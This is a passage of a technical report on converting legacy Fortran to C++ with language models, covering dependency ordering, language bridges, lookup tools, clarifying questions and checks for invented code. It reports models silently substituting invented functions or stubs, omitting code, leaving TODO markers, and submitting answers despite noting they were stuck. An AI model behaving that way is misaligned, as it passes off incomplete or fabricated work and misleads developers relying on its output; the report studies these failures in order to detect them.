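Instructions to write less can also make a model omit code that the developer needs. Suppose `force.f90` contained its own statement function, `sq(x) = x*x`, and the prompt included "define no function except `pair_force`". To comply, the model would have to drop `sq` or leave a call to something that no longer exists. "Keep the output minimal" is worse because it doesn't define the minimum. A model can also overuse the permission to leave calls unresolved, for example by applying it to a built-in function like `reshape` that is merely hard to convert. The worked prompt limits that permission to functions that meet three conditions that a developer can check.

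Models also omit code without such instructions. In the five-model comparison, Mistral-7B only partly converted a variable called `Fcc`, and the OpenAI forum user received outlines in place of long stretches of Fortran. When Marzlin and colleagues asked models to translate GPU instructions, 2.7% of 650 attempts ended in a refusal or incomplete code. In another 18.2%, the output still contained instructions from the old system. It isn't clear how much a request for brevity would raise these rates in a current model.

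Anthropic's sample instruction for Claude Fable 5 is meant to prevent both errors, warning against unneeded features as well as "half-finished implementations". The same guide describes another kind of omission: late in a long session, the model occasionally states its next step and then stops without doing it. For unattended work, Anthropic suggests telling the model to check its last paragraph before finishing and to carry out any plan or promise it finds there.

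Listing what the output must contain is more precise than asking for completeness in general. The symbol index already records the functions and subroutines in each target file, so a script can add a line such as "This file defines `pair_force` and `pair_energy`; convert both." The closing tags also help detect truncated output, because an answer that hits its token limit partway through the C++ will have no `</csource>` at the end. All the models in Dhruv and Dubey's comparison ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

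If the model leaves out a function that other files call, the linker will report it. A missing branch or loop inside `pair_force` would cause no error, so the first rule in the prompt requires every statement, not just every function.

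## Converting dependencies first

The prompt for `pair_force` could quote a real C++ declaration because someone had already converted `damp.f90`. A project can make this possible for almost every file by converting *callees*, the functions that other functions call, before their *callers*. A script that builds the prompt for a caller can then copy each declaration from an existing header, and the compiler can check the new calls against that header. This order helps the model only if the prompt includes the declarations, because a model that doesn't receive the declaration of `damp` still has to guess it, even if `damp.cpp` exists.

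### Sorting five routines

A *topological order* lists every routine after all the routines it calls. Suppose the particle program has `damp`, `pair_force` and three more routines. `dist` calculates the distance between two particles, `step` moves all the particles forward by a short time, and `simulate` calls `step` repeatedly.

The order comes from counting the unconverted routines that each routine calls. Routines with a count of zero come first. Once they are all converted, the counts are updated and the process repeats. The starting counts come from the call graph, which the indexing tools can produce.

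| Routine | Calls | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `damp` | nothing | 0 | converted | converted | converted |
| `dist` | nothing | 0 | converted | converted | converted |
| `pair_force` | `damp` | 1 | 0 | converted | converted |
| `step` | `dist`, `pair_force` | 2 | 1 | 0 | converted |
| `simulate` | `step` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Round 4 converts `simulate`. The dependency count should also include modules that define types or constants, since a caller needs them as much as it needs a function.

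Now suppose that `step` also calls `simulate`, to repeat an interval in smaller steps when a particle has moved too far. After round 2, `step` and `simulate` each have a count of 1 because each depends on the other. Neither count can reach zero, so the sort stops.

One remedy is to convert both routines in a single prompt. The model then has both bodies, and the rest of the sort treats the pair as one routine. The alternative is to fix both interfaces before converting either body:

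```cpp
// motion.hpp
void step(Particles& p, double dt);
void simulate(Particles& p, double duration, double dt);
```

When two routines call each other, one option is to fix their C++ interfaces before converting either, then include the other routine's declaration in each prompt. For a small cycle, it is simpler to convert the routines together in a single prompt. Fixing the interfaces works for cycles too large for one prompt, but someone has to choose the arguments before finding out whether they suit the C++ code. *His2Trans* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the interfaces first when converting C to Rust, and compiles the whole project afterwards to check that the functions agree.

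Fortran does not allow modules to import each other in a circle, so the modules of a program that compiles can always be ordered so that each comes after the ones it imports. Cycles can still occur between routines, or between two files that each call a routine in the other.

### The Columbia land model

Lahlou and colleagues at Columbia University used this kind of ordering to convert their plant-canopy model from Fortran to JAX, a Python library for fast array calculations. In an example from their slides, a module called `SoilTemperatureMod` uses a data type called `soil_state_type`, which another module defines. If the language model converts `SoilTemperatureMod` first, it has to guess what the type contains. If other modules use the same type, each conversion could contain a different guess.

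The project sorted 73 modules into 12 levels so that each module depended only on modules in earlier levels. The prompt for a module included the converted signatures of everything it imported. For the module with 40 imports, the prompt contained up to 40 signatures plus 1,511 lines of Fortran. The project assigned demanding modules like this one to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Agents compared the converted modules' results with recorded Fortran results and repaired the modules whose results differed.

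Lahlou and colleagues write that this order eliminates guessed types, but they did not test the pipeline with a different order. Even with this order, when agents assembled the complete model, they found mismatched array shapes and indexing conventions between modules, which the tests of individual modules had not exposed. The model matched the Fortran version after the agents fixed these mismatches.

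The slides state that dependency ordering "reduces LLM errors by 30.8%", but they cite RustRepoTrans, a benchmark that did not test conversion order. In *Repository-level Code Translation Benchmark Targeting Rust*, Ou, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to translate 375 functions from real projects into Rust. They compared the results with scores on CodeTransOcean, an older benchmark of self-contained programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 74.3% of the CodeTransOcean tasks on the first try but only 43.5% of the RustRepoTrans tasks. The slides' figure almost certainly comes from this difference of 30.8 percentage points, which shows how much worse one model did on code with project dependencies.

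RustRepoTrans suggests that converting dependencies first is not enough on its own, because models still failed many tasks when given the context this order is meant to provide. Each prompt gave the signature of the Rust function to write, along with the existing Rust functions, types and variables it needed. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, solved only 51.5% of the tasks on the first try and 62.1% after one chance to fix errors. Ou and colleagues examined the translations that did not compile and attributed 38.6% of the errors to wrong assumptions about functions, such as expecting a function to work exactly as it did in the original language. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make better use of converted interfaces.

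### Converting files in batches

*DepWareTrans* (Chand, Pretschner and colleagues, 2026) has the best numbers on grouping files. Its main test was converting STAR, a company's time-tracking application with 1,470 Java files and about 51,000 lines, to Kotlin using GPT-5.3 Codex. Java and Kotlin code can run together in one program, so the original tests still worked when only some of the files had been converted.

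DepWareTrans first merges each set of files that depend on each other in a cycle into one unit. It then groups the units into batches of up to 25 files, splitting very large cycles if necessary. Everything a batch depends on should be in the batch or already converted. The prompt contains the full source of the batch and selected signatures and types from related files. After each attempt, the system rebuilds the whole application, runs its tests and returns any errors to the model.

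Chand and colleagues compared this with converting one file at a time, with up to ten attempts per file. The table gives the percentage of files or batches that compiled and passed all the tests.

| Program | Single files with error feedback | Batches without feedback | Batches with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| commons-csv | 58.33% | 66.66% | 91.67% |
| commons-text | 8.04% | 100% | 100% |
| STAR | 9.39% | 7.84% | 100% |

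Batching alone solved the whole problem for commons-text, a text-processing library, while STAR also needed feedback. In commons-csv, the remaining failure was one class of about 3,000 lines that much of the library uses. Across the three programs, batching reduced token use from 16.9 million to 5.0 million and took about the same time, roughly 22 hours.

Chand and colleagues found that 97% of the error messages from the single-file failures in STAR were "cannot find symbol", meaning that the compiler could not find a name the code used. Converting dependencies first should prevent these errors, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the order. The single-file prompts contained only the file being converted, while the batch prompts also included related files and signatures. A fairer comparison would convert single files in dependency order and give the model the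 interfaces of the files they use.

The batches also had no limit on attempts, though this mattered little. On STAR, 98% of batches had passed after eight rounds of feedback, and only one needed more than ten. Chand and colleagues did not count invented definitions, so their results show that batches build and pass tests more often but do not show that the model invents fewer definitions.

### Splitting large files

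A file can also be too large to convert well in one prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMigrate*, used GPT-4o to convert parts of the Linux kernel from C to Rust and found that the model often replaced long stretches of code with brief comments. This happened in 1.67% of cases for code under 200 lines and 47.4% for code of about 700 lines.

LLMigrate therefore splits each kernel module into functions and converts callees first. The kernel's in-memory file system, `ramfs`, has 21 functions that together refer to 53 external functions and 31 external variables. For each function, the tool searches the kernel for every name the function uses but does not define, then adds its declaration, but not its body, to the prompt.

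GPT-4o's answer may still contain its own versions of the external functions and types. LLMigrate keeps only the requested function and discards the rest. It takes type definitions from BindGen, a rule-based converter, and function definitions from the results of earlier conversions. It then compiles the code and adds whatever the compiler reports as missing. For `pair_force`, a script doing the same would save the converted routine, discard any `damp` that came with it, and include the existing `damp.hpp`. This removes an invented definition even if the prompt failed to prevent it.

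When GPT-4o converted the whole `ramfs` module at once, it omitted code from 76.67% of the functions. LLMigrate reduced that share to zero. Across three modules, people had to change less than 15% of the final lines. They still fixed 140 type errors in `ramfs`, so discarding the model's extra code did not ensure that the remaining code fit together. For example, if the model wrote `pair_force` to call a version of `damp` it had invented, deleting that version could leave a call with the wrong arguments.

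### Testing one function while the others are simulated

Converting callees first also means that a mistake in `damp` can make the tests of `pair_force`, `step` and `simulate` fail, even if their own code is correct. *MOCKINGBIRD* (Ke, Ibrahimzada and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing each function separately. Its system, which converts Java to Python, first runs the original program's tests and records each function's inputs and outputs, along with any other data the function changes. It then tests each converted function with *mocks*, which stand in for the functions it calls and replay their recorded results.

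Suppose the Fortran program called `pair_force` with r = 2 and q = 1. The recording would show that `damp(2.0)` returned 0.400704 and that the force was 0.100176. The test of the C++ `pair_force` would replace `damp` with a mock that returns 0.400704, so it would work even if nobody had converted `damp`. It would then check for a force of 0.100176. If the conversion had left out the division by `r * r`, the function would return 0.400704 and the test would fail.

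Ke and colleagues tested the system on 4,643 functions from ten Java projects. With an older open model, DeepSeekCoder-33B, 52.8% of the functions passed, compared with 24.5% for an earlier system called AlphaTrans. Much of the difference arose because the new system could test 83.2% of the functions, while AlphaTrans could test 40.7%. A manual check of 700 functions found one wrong conversion that had passed the tests using mocks and two correct ones that had failed them.

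The mocks contain real recorded values, whereas a mock written by a language model could repeat the model's own wrong guess. The mocks also stay in the test files, so they cannot end up in the finished program. But passing a test that uses them does not show that the converted `pair_force` and `damp` work together, so the test would miss errors like Columbia's mismatched arrays.

When calls form a cycle, the system ignores some of them when choosing the conversion order. It therefore converts some callers before their callees, but it can still test those callers using the mocks.

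### Deliberate placeholders

Some conversion systems create stubs on purpose. *EvoC2Rust* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts by generating an empty Rust version of a C project, in which every function has its final name and arguments but only an `unimplemented!()` marker as its body. This empty project compiles, and the system then replaces the markers with converted functions one at a time. *RustMap* (2025) similarly creates temporary files for the pieces of a project and merges them at the end.

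Rust needs these markers because an ordinary Rust function cannot be declared in one place and defined in another. A C++ file can compile with just a declaration of `damp`, so a placeholder is needed only to link or run the program before `damp` is ready. The build tools could generate one:

```cpp
// placeholders.cpp: generated; do not edit
#include <stdexcept>
#include "damp.hpp"

double damp(double r) {
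    throw std::logic_error("damp has not been converted");
}
```

Unlike the stub that returned 1.0, this placeholder stops the program with an error instead of producing a believable wrong force. The tools also keep it in a known file, so a script can list every placeholder and block release builds until none remain. When someone adds the real `damp.cpp`, the script removes the placeholder. If it doesn't, the linker will normally report two definitions.

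The model converting `pair_force` should not write the placeholder, because it can't check whether the build already has one, and a placeholder in `force.cpp` would be missing from the list. A coding agent can still create placeholders as a separate job. In ORBIT, Farrukh and colleagues have an agent build the empty project first, adding types, then function signatures, then tests. The system checks that the project compiles before any function is converted. Some of its agents replaced markers with TODO comments, so the system also needs to check that real code replaces each marker.

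### Calling the old Fortran

Converting Fortran to C++ seldom requires placeholders, because the old program already contains a working `damp`. The new C++ can call it through a *bridge*, a thin layer of code that connects two languages. CodeScribe's Fortran interface lets old Fortran call new C++, and this bridge works in the opposite direction:

```fortran
function damp_bridge(r) bind(c, name="damp_bridge") result(w)
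  use, intrinsic :: iso_c_binding, only: c_double
  implicit none
  real(c_double), value :: r
  real(c_double) :: w
  double precision, external :: damp
  w = damp(r)
end function damp_bridge
```

The `bind(c)` part gives the function a name that C++ can find, and `value` makes it accept a number the way C++ normally passes one. The C++ header is then:

```cpp
// damp.hpp, while damp is still in Fortran
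extern "C" double damp_bridge(double r);
inline double damp(double r) { return damp_bridge(r); }
```

The converted `force.cpp` includes this header and calls `damp(r)`, which still runs the original formula, so nobody needs to write a replacement. After converting `damp.f90`, the developer changes the header to `double damp(double r);`, deletes the bridge, and recompiles `force.cpp` without editing it. With bridges, a project can convert `pair_force` before `damp` and still give the model a real interface.

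Bridges for arrays are harder to write because Fortran stores a two-dimensional array column by column, while C++ code usually stores it row by row. A bridge that passes the data unchanged can swap the two indices. Linck and colleagues faced the same difference when converting Fortran to JAX. Their system generates bridges with ordinary software, using the argument types and array dimensions that its parser recorded, so the language model does not have to handle the difference in each function. The system tests every bridge by comparing a call through it with a direct call to the converted code. The generator currently turns arrays of integers or true/false values into floating-point numbers. This did not affect their rain simulation, which passes no such arrays, but another program might need them.

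Bridges also help when a conversion fails. According to Ke and colleagues, Oxidizer replaces incorrectly translated functions with wrappers that call the originals. The program can keep running while someone works on a better translation, and there is less need for the model to submit a stub.

The functions that connect the two languages must keep compatible arguments while both are in use. Wang, Liu and colleagues' C-to-Rust system deliberately keeps some of these functions C-like. On ten parts of the OpenHarmony operating system, its code passed an average of 94.92% of the tests. Claude Code, which did not have to preserve the C-compatible functions, produced code that all compiled but passed 80.08%. The two systems used different models and instructions, so how they handled these functions may explain only some of the difference.

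### What ordering costs

Errors in early conversions can spread to later ones. If the first version of `damp` takes the squared distance instead of the distance, its declaration is still `double damp(double r);`, so the compiler cannot detect the change. Later callers may then copy the mistake, or pass the ordinary distance and get the wrong force. In MCFM, a bad decision about how to convert `dp` could mean editing more than 200 files. It makes sense to review and test the most widely used routines before converting anything that depends on them.

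An early interface can also preserve a design that the project was meant to replace. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes converting 40,000 lines of an energy company's Fortran 77 to C++. At first, one agent converted each subroutine independently. The resulting C++ worked but still read like Fortran, and its global structures reproduced the original blocks of shared global variables.

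Mistral then divided the call tree into largely independent sections of less than about 10,000 lines. The agents proposed a C++ design for each section, and an engineer reviewed it before the agents converted any code. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) similarly criticizes systems that start with an empty copy of a C project, because the resulting Rust keeps the C layout and a lot of unsafe code.

Strict ordering also limits how much work can happen at once. The five routines in the example need four rounds, and only `damp` and `dist` can be converted together. The Columbia project could never convert more than 15 modules at once, and at most levels it could convert fewer. If every module took equally long, converting the 73 modules in 12 rounds would be about six times as fast as converting them one at a time, even with unlimited agents. In practice, one slow module can hold up everything that depends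 on it.

Defining all the interfaces in advance removes most of this delay, because agents can then convert the bodies in any order. But a mistake in an interface would affect many conversions before anyone had tested it. A project could limit that risk by converting the most widely used routines first, in dependency order, then defining the remaining interfaces and converting the rest in parallel.

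## Letting the model ask or look things up

Even with a good index and a sensible conversion order, someone has to decide in advance what each prompt contains. If the entry for `damp` leaves out a setup call, the model converting `pair_force` won't have that information. Alternatively, the model can be allowed to request information while it works, from a script, search tools or a person.

### Requesting a missing function

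An early version of this idea comes from bug-finding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) describes LLift, a system that used GPT-4 to check suspected cases of the Linux kernel reading a variable before it was set. GPT-4 often needed to know what other functions did to judge a case, but the relevant code could easily exceed its limit of 32,000 tokens.

LLift therefore started with a small piece of code and told GPT-4 to signal when it lacked a function's definition. The request had to follow a fixed pattern in JSON, a text format for structured data:

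```json
[{"type": "function_def", "name": "some_func"}]
```

A script looked for this pattern in each answer, found the function in the Linux source, and sent back its code and comments. The loop ended when GPT-4 made no more requests or the script could not find the function.

In code conversion, the model can usually request an interface instead of a full definition. Suppose the prompt for `pair_force` explains the format but has no entry for `damp`. The model's first answer would then contain only a request:

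```json
[{"type": "interface", "name": "damp"}]
```

The script looks up `damp` in the symbol index, reads the current header and returns:

```json
{"name": "damp",
 "status": "found",
 "include": "damp.hpp",
 "declaration": "double damp(double r);",
 "meaning": "factor from 0 to 1; r is the distance, not its square"}
```

The model's second answer is the finished `force.cpp`, which includes `damp.hpp` and does not define `damp`. The answer contains no further request, so the loop ends. If the model needed to check whether `damp` changes `r`, it could send a `function_def` request first.

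LLift averaged 2.78 exchanges and about 7,000 tokens per case, with a maximum of 8 exchanges. But four of roughly 800 cases exceeded the context window as GPT-4 followed calls into deeper functions.

It is unclear how much the requests improved the results. Li and colleagues compared versions of LLift on 13 real bugs and 27 false alarms. Adding the request loop to a simpler version raised the number of bugs found from 5 to 6 but lowered the number of false alarms correctly dismissed from 13 to 5. When they also split the task into two conversations and had GPT-4 check its own answers, LLift found all 13 bugs and dismissed 25 false alarms. They did not test those two additions without the request loop.

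The protocol also depends on the model detecting that it lacks information. GPT-4 requested the definition of `p9pdu_readf`, an obscure kernel function, but not of `sscanf`, a standard C function that it could already describe correctly. Google's Bard tended to answer without requesting anything. `damp` is risky because its name suggests what it does, so a model might write a plausible body without requesting the real one.

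### Search tools

A model can also search the code itself. Yang and colleagues, who ran the experiments on fuzzing harnesses, built a system called HarnessAgent that gives the model seven search tools. Four find the definition, declaration, header file, and uses of a function or type. Another looks for functions that set up or clean up a given structure, the kind of information the model lacked when it invented `create_buffer_mock`. The last two show the code around a chosen line and list the project's existing harnesses.

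HarnessAgent sends most searches first to the language server clangd. If clangd finds several matches, HarnessAgent chooses the one whose namespace (the named group of code it belongs to) fits best. If clangd fails, HarnessAgent searches the files for the name and uses the Tree-sitter parser to extract the matching code.

The table shows how often each kind of search returned something. Fuzz Introspector is an older analysis tool that received the same requests.

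| Search for | Requests | HarnessAgent | Fuzz Introspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | 840 | 94.29% | 50.95% |
| Declaration | 640 | 93.91% | 58.28% |
| Definition | 692 | 93.79% | 65.75% |
| References (places that use a name) | 484 | 66.54% | 19.42% |
| Code at a given line | 1,941 | 96.70% | 94.85% |

The fallback parser accounted for 5 to 11 percentage points of the first three rates and 19 points of the rate for references. These figures count any non-empty reply, including wrong ones. An empty reply can be correct, because some functions have no callers and some requested names do not exist.

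A third of the searches for references returned nothing, although existing calls were the most useful context in Yang and colleagues' earlier experiment. A conversion project could avoid some of these failures by collecting one good example call per function in advance.

Yang and colleagues tested HarnessAgent on 243 functions, 65 in C and 178 in C++, using GPT-5-Mini. The table shows the success rates after up to three attempts per function.

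| System | Source of context | C | C++ | Functions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | Error messages only | 60.00% | 55.06% | 137 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | Fixed context, plus rules for known errors | 55.38% | 54.49% | 133 |
| LLM4FDG | Fixed context, plus code for the function in the error message | 69.23% | 64.04% | 159 |
| Sherpa | A coding agent's own searches | 18.46% | 24.72% | 56 |
| HarnessAgent | Minimal context plus seven tools | 87.69% | 81.46% | 202 |

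The raw model used the same pipeline as HarnessAgent but had no tools or project context, so the 65 extra functions are a fair measure of what the tools and context added. But the benefit depended on the model. On the first attempt in C, the tools and context raised GPT-5-Mini's success rate by 26 points and Qwen3-Coder's by only 9.

Yang and colleagues also removed some of the tools one at a time. Removing the header search lowered the success rate most, by 16.92 points in C and 21.35 in C++. Removing the line viewer lowered it by 13.84 and 8.99 points, and removing the reference search lowered it by 7.69 and 7.30. Removing the definition search lowered the C++ rate by only 6.18 points, but the model could still read many definitions with the line viewer, so the small drop does not prove that definitions matter little.

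The searches made HarnessAgent more expensive, at $0.215 per successful function compared with $0.057 to $0.138 for the raw model and the two fixed pipelines. It used 65 million input tokens, nearly ten times as many as LLM4FDG. If converting a file cost the same as writing a harness, 475 files would cost about $100, which is little compared with a developer's time, though a stronger model would cost more.

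clangd does not read Fortran, so a tool for converting Fortran to C++ would also need the symbol index. A call such as `find_symbol("damp")` could check the converted files first and then the index, so the model would get the current C++ interface whenever one exists.

### Leaving the search to an agent

HarnessAgent lets the model choose its searches, but ordinary software still controls when to compile, what to check and when to retry. Sherpa leaves nearly all of these decisions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Yang and colleagues' first experiment, on 85 C functions, Sherpa produced 9 working harnesses, far fewer than either fixed pipeline did.

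They give several reasons. The agent often created a new harness but then ran the project's old one. It also caused many build errors and could not fix them within the allowed number of attempts. Sherpa gave it no usage examples or instructions for adding a harness to the build, so it spent much of its time searching the project for them.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to Sherpa, which is designed to choose promising functions itself, while the other two systems write harnesses for functions that someone else chose. It also covered only one agent-managed system, so it is weak evidence against coding agents in general.

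Current agents are much better at working in large projects. In October 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* showed Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solving 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long software tasks in public projects. Such an agent would probably get past many of the build errors that stopped Sherpa. But restructuring code without changing its behavior is closer to conversion, and the top score on a test of that was only 59.05%, by GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

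Nobody seems to have repeated the harness experiment with these agents. The figure of 9 is probably too low for them, but a fixed pipeline can still guarantee that every file goes through the same lookup, build and checks, regardless of the model's skill. The agents in the RepoReuse benchmark, by contrast, read less of the original project as their work went on.

### Whether models ask people

Some facts are not in the code, such as which of two old formulas the physicists now trust. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether agents ask about such gaps. It has 300 tasks, half changes to real software projects and half database queries. People edited each task so that three to five necessary details were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

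The agent could not find or reasonably guess these details, but it could use a tool, `ask_human()`. Another language model played the human. It answered questions that addressed one of the gaps and replied "irrelevant question" to any others. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass a task. The table shows the results for the software tasks, where a task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

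| Model | Passed with all details supplied | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The models had the skill to do most of the tasks but asked about fewer than 40% of the gaps. The GPT models usually proceeded on wrong assumptions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

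The models did better on database queries, where Claude asked questions about 61% of the gaps. That fell to 11% when it could read only the task description and not explore the database. Many gaps became visible only during the work, so asking the model for questions at the start would miss them.

Training can improve how models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding each question that addressed a real gap and penalizing irrelevant or repeated ones. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks.

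Newer models are far better at asking. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.33 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32 in the benchmark's online ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, compared with 9.67 for GPT-5.4. The scores appear to be pass rates over all 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 in the ranking but averaged about 24% in the paper, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. That difference is still too small to explain the improvement.

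These agents also had an explicit instruction to use `ask_human()` when they could not resolve something themselves. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) found that older models almost never asked questions about incomplete bug reports unless the prompt told them to. A conversion prompt should therefore include a way to ask and an instruction to use it.

More reasoning may not be enough to make a model ask. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted details from 419 programming problems and found that extra reasoning improved the models' code but barely improved their ability to notice the gaps. A follow-up paper, *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on these problems at a low reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the necessary questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%.

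The CONTRA system improves on this by testing each question before asking it. It writes two plausible answers, generates programs based on each, and runs them on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. With this method and a final step that drops questions already resolved, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the necessary questions, and half of the questions it asked were necessary.

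A similar test works for `pair_force`, except that it compares versions of the converted file. The formula inside `damp` does not affect `force.cpp`, so the model does not need to ask about it. But whether `damp` changes `r` matters, because it affects the declaration.

### What to supply and what to leave to lookup

Anything a script can find reliably should already be in the prompt. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had to ask for requirements with agents that were given them, using 100 software projects adapted from paid freelance jobs and another model as the client. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could question the client before starting, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the beginning. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. These projects involved writing new software, and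 a conversion starts with much more information, but a model can fall short for the same reasons, by failing to ask or by misunderstanding the answer.

Lookup is better when it is hard to predict what the model will need, such as a setup call, the fields of an unfamiliar type, or a second example when the first does not fit. The list in the prompt should include a note on what it omits, since a partial list can make an agent less likely to search.

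The model should ask a person only as a last resort. In Ambig-SWE, agents could ask a simulated user which files to change, although they could have found this in the code. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% of the problems where it got this information and 61% of the others. Qwen 3 Coder solved 52% with it and 55% without it, and often searched for the files again after the user had named them. The models chose when to ask, so the differences may partly reflect which problems were harder. A person's time is better spent on decisions, such as what `dp` should become in C++.

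When a lookup fails, the reply should tell the model what to do next. LLift told GPT-4 to continue and infer what the missing function did. That can work in bug-finding, where a person reviews the reported bugs, but in code conversion it would encourage the model to invent a body. A safer reply for `damp` would be:

```json
{"name": "damp",
 "status": "not found",
 "used_in_target_file": true,
 "searched": ["symbol index", "converted headers", "linked libraries"],
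 "files_not_parsed": ["src/tables.f90"],
 "next_step": "Declare damp with the types the Fortran shows, keep the call, and list it under unresolved. Do not write a body."}
```

The `used_in_target_file` field separates two kinds of failed lookup. If the Fortran calls `damp`, the index is probably missing an entry for it. If the model searches for `damping_factor`, which appears nowhere in the target file, it may have made up the name. In that case, the reply should tell the model to check the original call instead of declaring a new function.

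The script should also limit repeated searches, because an agent that keeps trying variations of a name may eventually accept the wrong match. After two or three failures, the agent can list the name under `unresolved` and finish the rest of the file. Some models report their assumptions even without such a list. In *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday tasks, most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions when information was missing, while Qwen and Google models more often left them out. Requiring the list makes this reporting depend less on the choice of model.

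If 30 files call the same missing function, a script can combine the 30 reports of it into one question for the developer. The answer should go into the symbol index so that later prompts include it.

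## Checking the output for invented code

A model can have the correct entry for `damp` and still write its own version. DeepSeek V3.2 did the equivalent in about a third of the fuzzing harnesses that passed every other check. A converted file therefore needs a separate check for invented code before it is added to the project. The symbol index already holds most of the information required for this check.

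### The procedure

A script can check `force.cpp` in six steps:

1. Parse the file and list every function, type and global variable it defines.
2. Remove the names that the prompt requested, which here are `pair_force` and `pair_force_wrapper`.
3. Look up each remaining name in the symbol index and in the original Fortran file.
4. Compile the file with the project's real headers.
5. Link it with the rest of the project.
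6. Run it and compare the results with the Fortran program's.

The lookup in step 3 decides what happens to each leftover name:

| Result of the lookup | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Another project file defines it | `damp` | Reject the file, because the model has written a second copy |
| It is `main` | `main` | Reject, unless the target file is the main program |
| The target Fortran file defines it | `sq`, from the statement function `sq(x) = x*x` | Keep it |
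| No file defines it | `damping_factor` | Show it to a person |

A name in the last row may be a harmless helper, but it may also be an invented `damp` under a new name:

```cpp
double damping_factor(double r) { return std::exp(-r); }

void pair_force(double r, double q, double& f) {
    f = q * damping_factor(r) / (r * r);
}
```

This file compiles and links, since nothing else in the project is called `damping_factor`. The model could even write `std::exp(-r)` directly inside `pair_force`, which would leave no extra definition to find. In both cases the call to `damp` has disappeared, and the compiled file shows this. On Linux, `nm -C force.o` marks the ordinary functions that a file defines with `T` and those it needs from elsewhere with `U`. For a correct conversion, leaving out the wrapper, the list is:

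```
U damp(double)
T pair_force(double, double, double&)
```

If `damp` is missing from the `U` lines, the model has replaced it. A script can get the expected names by running `nm -u` on the old Fortran object file. The script has to allow for built-in functions, which become C++ library calls, and for bridges, which appear under names such as `damp_bridge`. It should also compile with optimization off, because an optimizer can merge a small function into its caller, which removes it from the list.

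### Running it on the four bad outputs

The table shows what happens to the bad conversions of `pair_force` from the start of this report. Redeclaration has two rows because its two versions fail in different places.

| Output | Steps 1–3 | Compile | Link | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented definition, `exp(-r)` | Fails: the index lists `damp` | Passes | Fails if the real `damp` is in the link | Fails at most distances |
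| Stub, `return 1.0` | Fails: the index lists `damp` | Passes | Fails if the real `damp` is in the link | Fails at short range, may pass at long range |
| Redeclaration, `double damp;` | Passes | Fails | Not reached | Not reached |
| Redeclaration, `float damp(double r);` | Passes | Fails only with the real header | Passes | Fails |
| Demonstration main program | Fails: nobody requested `main` | Passes | Fails if the real `main` is in the link | Not reached |

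Steps 1–3 miss both redeclarations because neither defines a function. The compiler accepts the invented formula and the stub because both have the right name and types.

Compiling with the real header catches more invented code. If the model left the header out, the GCC and Clang option `-include damp.hpp` inserts it. The compiler then rejects `float damp(double r);` because it contradicts the header. It also rejects a `static` copy of `damp`, which the linker could not detect. If the model wrote its own particle record with the fields in the wrong order, the compiler reports it as a second definition.

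Linking detects a copied `damp` only if the real one is linked with it. A static library can hide the conflict, so the script should pass `damp.o` to the linker directly or, with the GNU linker, use `--whole-archive` to load everything in the library. If the real `damp` is still in Fortran, only the index lookup finds the copy.

Tests depend on which inputs they use. With q = 1, the forces are:

| r | Correct force | With `exp(-r)` | With the stub |
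|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0064 | 90.5 | 100 |
| 1.55 | 0.08826 | 0.08834 | 0.4162 |
| 5 | 0.03999 | 0.00027 | 0.04000 |

The invented formula crosses the real one near r = 1.55, so it would pass a single test there with a tolerance of 0.1%. The stub would pass a single test at r = 5 with the same tolerance. Testing at all three distances catches both.

### Trimming the output

Some tools delete unrequested code instead of rejecting the file. The simplest method is a stop sequence, a piece of text that ends generation as soon as the model writes it. In *Explain-then-Translate*, Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had models explain a program before translating it, and used a new line starting with `#` to keep the explanation from continuing into the translation. That sequence would not suit C++, where `#include` starts the same way. A line starting with `int main(` would work for a demonstration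 program at the end of the file, but it would also cut off any code that would have followed.

Another method is to trim the finished output. In *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected 12,837 errors that 14 models made on short Python problems. They found three kinds that fixed rules could repair: missing imports, inconsistent indentation and redundant code. To remove redundant code, their tool, LlmFix, discards whatever follows the end of the requested function. Its three rules repaired 17.1% of the errors, and it took 11.5 milliseconds to run.

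That rule would often miss an invented `damp`. C++ code has to declare a function before calling it, so a model that writes its own `damp` will usually put it above `pair_force`. LlmFix removes only what comes below `pair_force`.

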